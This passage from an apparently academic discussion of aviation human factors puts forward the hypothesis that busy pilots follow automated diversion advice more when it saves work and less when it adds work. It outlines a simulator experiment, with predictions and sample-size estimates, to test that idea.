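Busy operators may follow advice more when doing so removes work and less when it adds work, which could reconcile many of these results. Accepting a prompt let the Army aviators hand off a task, whereas a crew advised to divert in the middle of an arrival has to consider another airport, talk to the controller and enter a new route.

The same recommendation can do either, depending on the situation. Suppose comparing several airports takes 90 seconds, checking one recommended airport takes 30 seconds, and setting up a diversion takes four minutes.

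- **The destination has closed.** The crew has to divert anyway. Following the advice takes four and a half minutes in total, and choosing an airport without it takes five and a half, so the advice saves a minute.
- **The destination is still open.** Continuing requires no new work, so following the advice adds four and a half minutes.

If this hypothesis is right, heavy workload would make the crew more likely to follow the advice in the first case and less likely to follow it in the second. In both cases, the crew would have less time to check whether the advice was right.

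None of these experiments tested the hypothesis directly, and some evidence does not fit it. In the 2005 drone experiment, busy student pilots were slower to look at the gauges when their system gave mostly false alarms than when it mostly missed failures. Looking at the gauges took the same work in both groups, so the kind of error the system made must also have mattered. Reading an explanation also adds work, yet Alami and colleagues found no significant effect of workload on how much people used explanations. Participants may have used the simple explanations instead of doing a longer check, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a decline.

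The importance of the task could also outweigh the work involved. Pilots who believe continuing would be dangerous have a strong reason to divert, however much work it takes. The hypothesis is more plausible for advice whose benefits are uncertain or modest.

### How to test the hypothesis with pilots

A test would have to vary how much work it takes to follow a recommendation while keeping the recommendation the same. Airline crews could fly a series of ten-minute descents in a simulator, with the destination airport closing during each one. The flight plan names an alternate airport, and a tablet recommends a different one. The crew can load the route to one of these two airports by pressing a single button but has to enter the route to the other by hand.

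The researchers would vary two things:

1. **Workload from other tasks.** In half of the descents, the autopilot is on and the radio is quiet. In the other half, one pilot flies by hand through turbulence, the controller calls often and the crew has a minor equipment fault to deal with.
2. **Which route is ready.** In half of the descents at each level of workload, the button loads the route to the recommended airport, so following the advice saves work. In the rest, it loads the route to the planned alternate, so following the advice adds work.

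The possible explanations predict different effects of heavy workload:

| Explanation | Recommended airport's route is ready | Alternate's route is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots choose the option with less work | Follow the advice more | Follow the advice less |
| Busy pilots depend more on advice in general | Follow the advice more | Follow the advice more |
| Busy pilots neglect advice in general | Follow the advice less | Follow the advice less |

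Crews might take a ready-made route as another recommendation. The researchers should therefore tell crews that the route is chosen at random, and make the button look the same each time.

Each crew could fly 16 descents, with correct advice in 12 and wrong advice in four. The wrong advice would contain an error that the crew could discover, such as a runway too short for a wet landing. The researchers would count how often crews accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. They would also measure flying accuracy and missed radio calls, because a crew could appear to handle the advice well while neglecting the aircraft.

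Half of the crews would also see a one-sentence reason with each recommendation. An eye tracker would show whether they read the reason and then looked at the airport data. If crews read the reason less when their workload is higher, it is probably competing with other tasks for their attention. If they keep reading it but stop looking at the data, they may be using the reason instead of checking for themselves.

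The experiment would need more pilots than most of the studies so far. Suppose crews follow 70 percent of the correct advice under light workload. Under heavy workload, they follow 85 percent when the recommended route is ready and 55 percent when the alternate is. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 70 crews if each made one decision in every combination of workload and route. If each made three, 24 crews would be enough, assuming the decisions are independent. But 24 crews would make only 24 decisions about wrong advice in each combination, so the experiment could detect only a large effect on those decisions.

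Crews who faced sixteen closed airports in one day would also be unusually ready for the next one. The researchers should randomize which combination comes first and report the first descent separately, because it would be closest to a real surprise. They could then repeat the experiment with the destination still open, so that crews could put off dealing with the recommendation altogether, as the captain in the bad-weather descent could.
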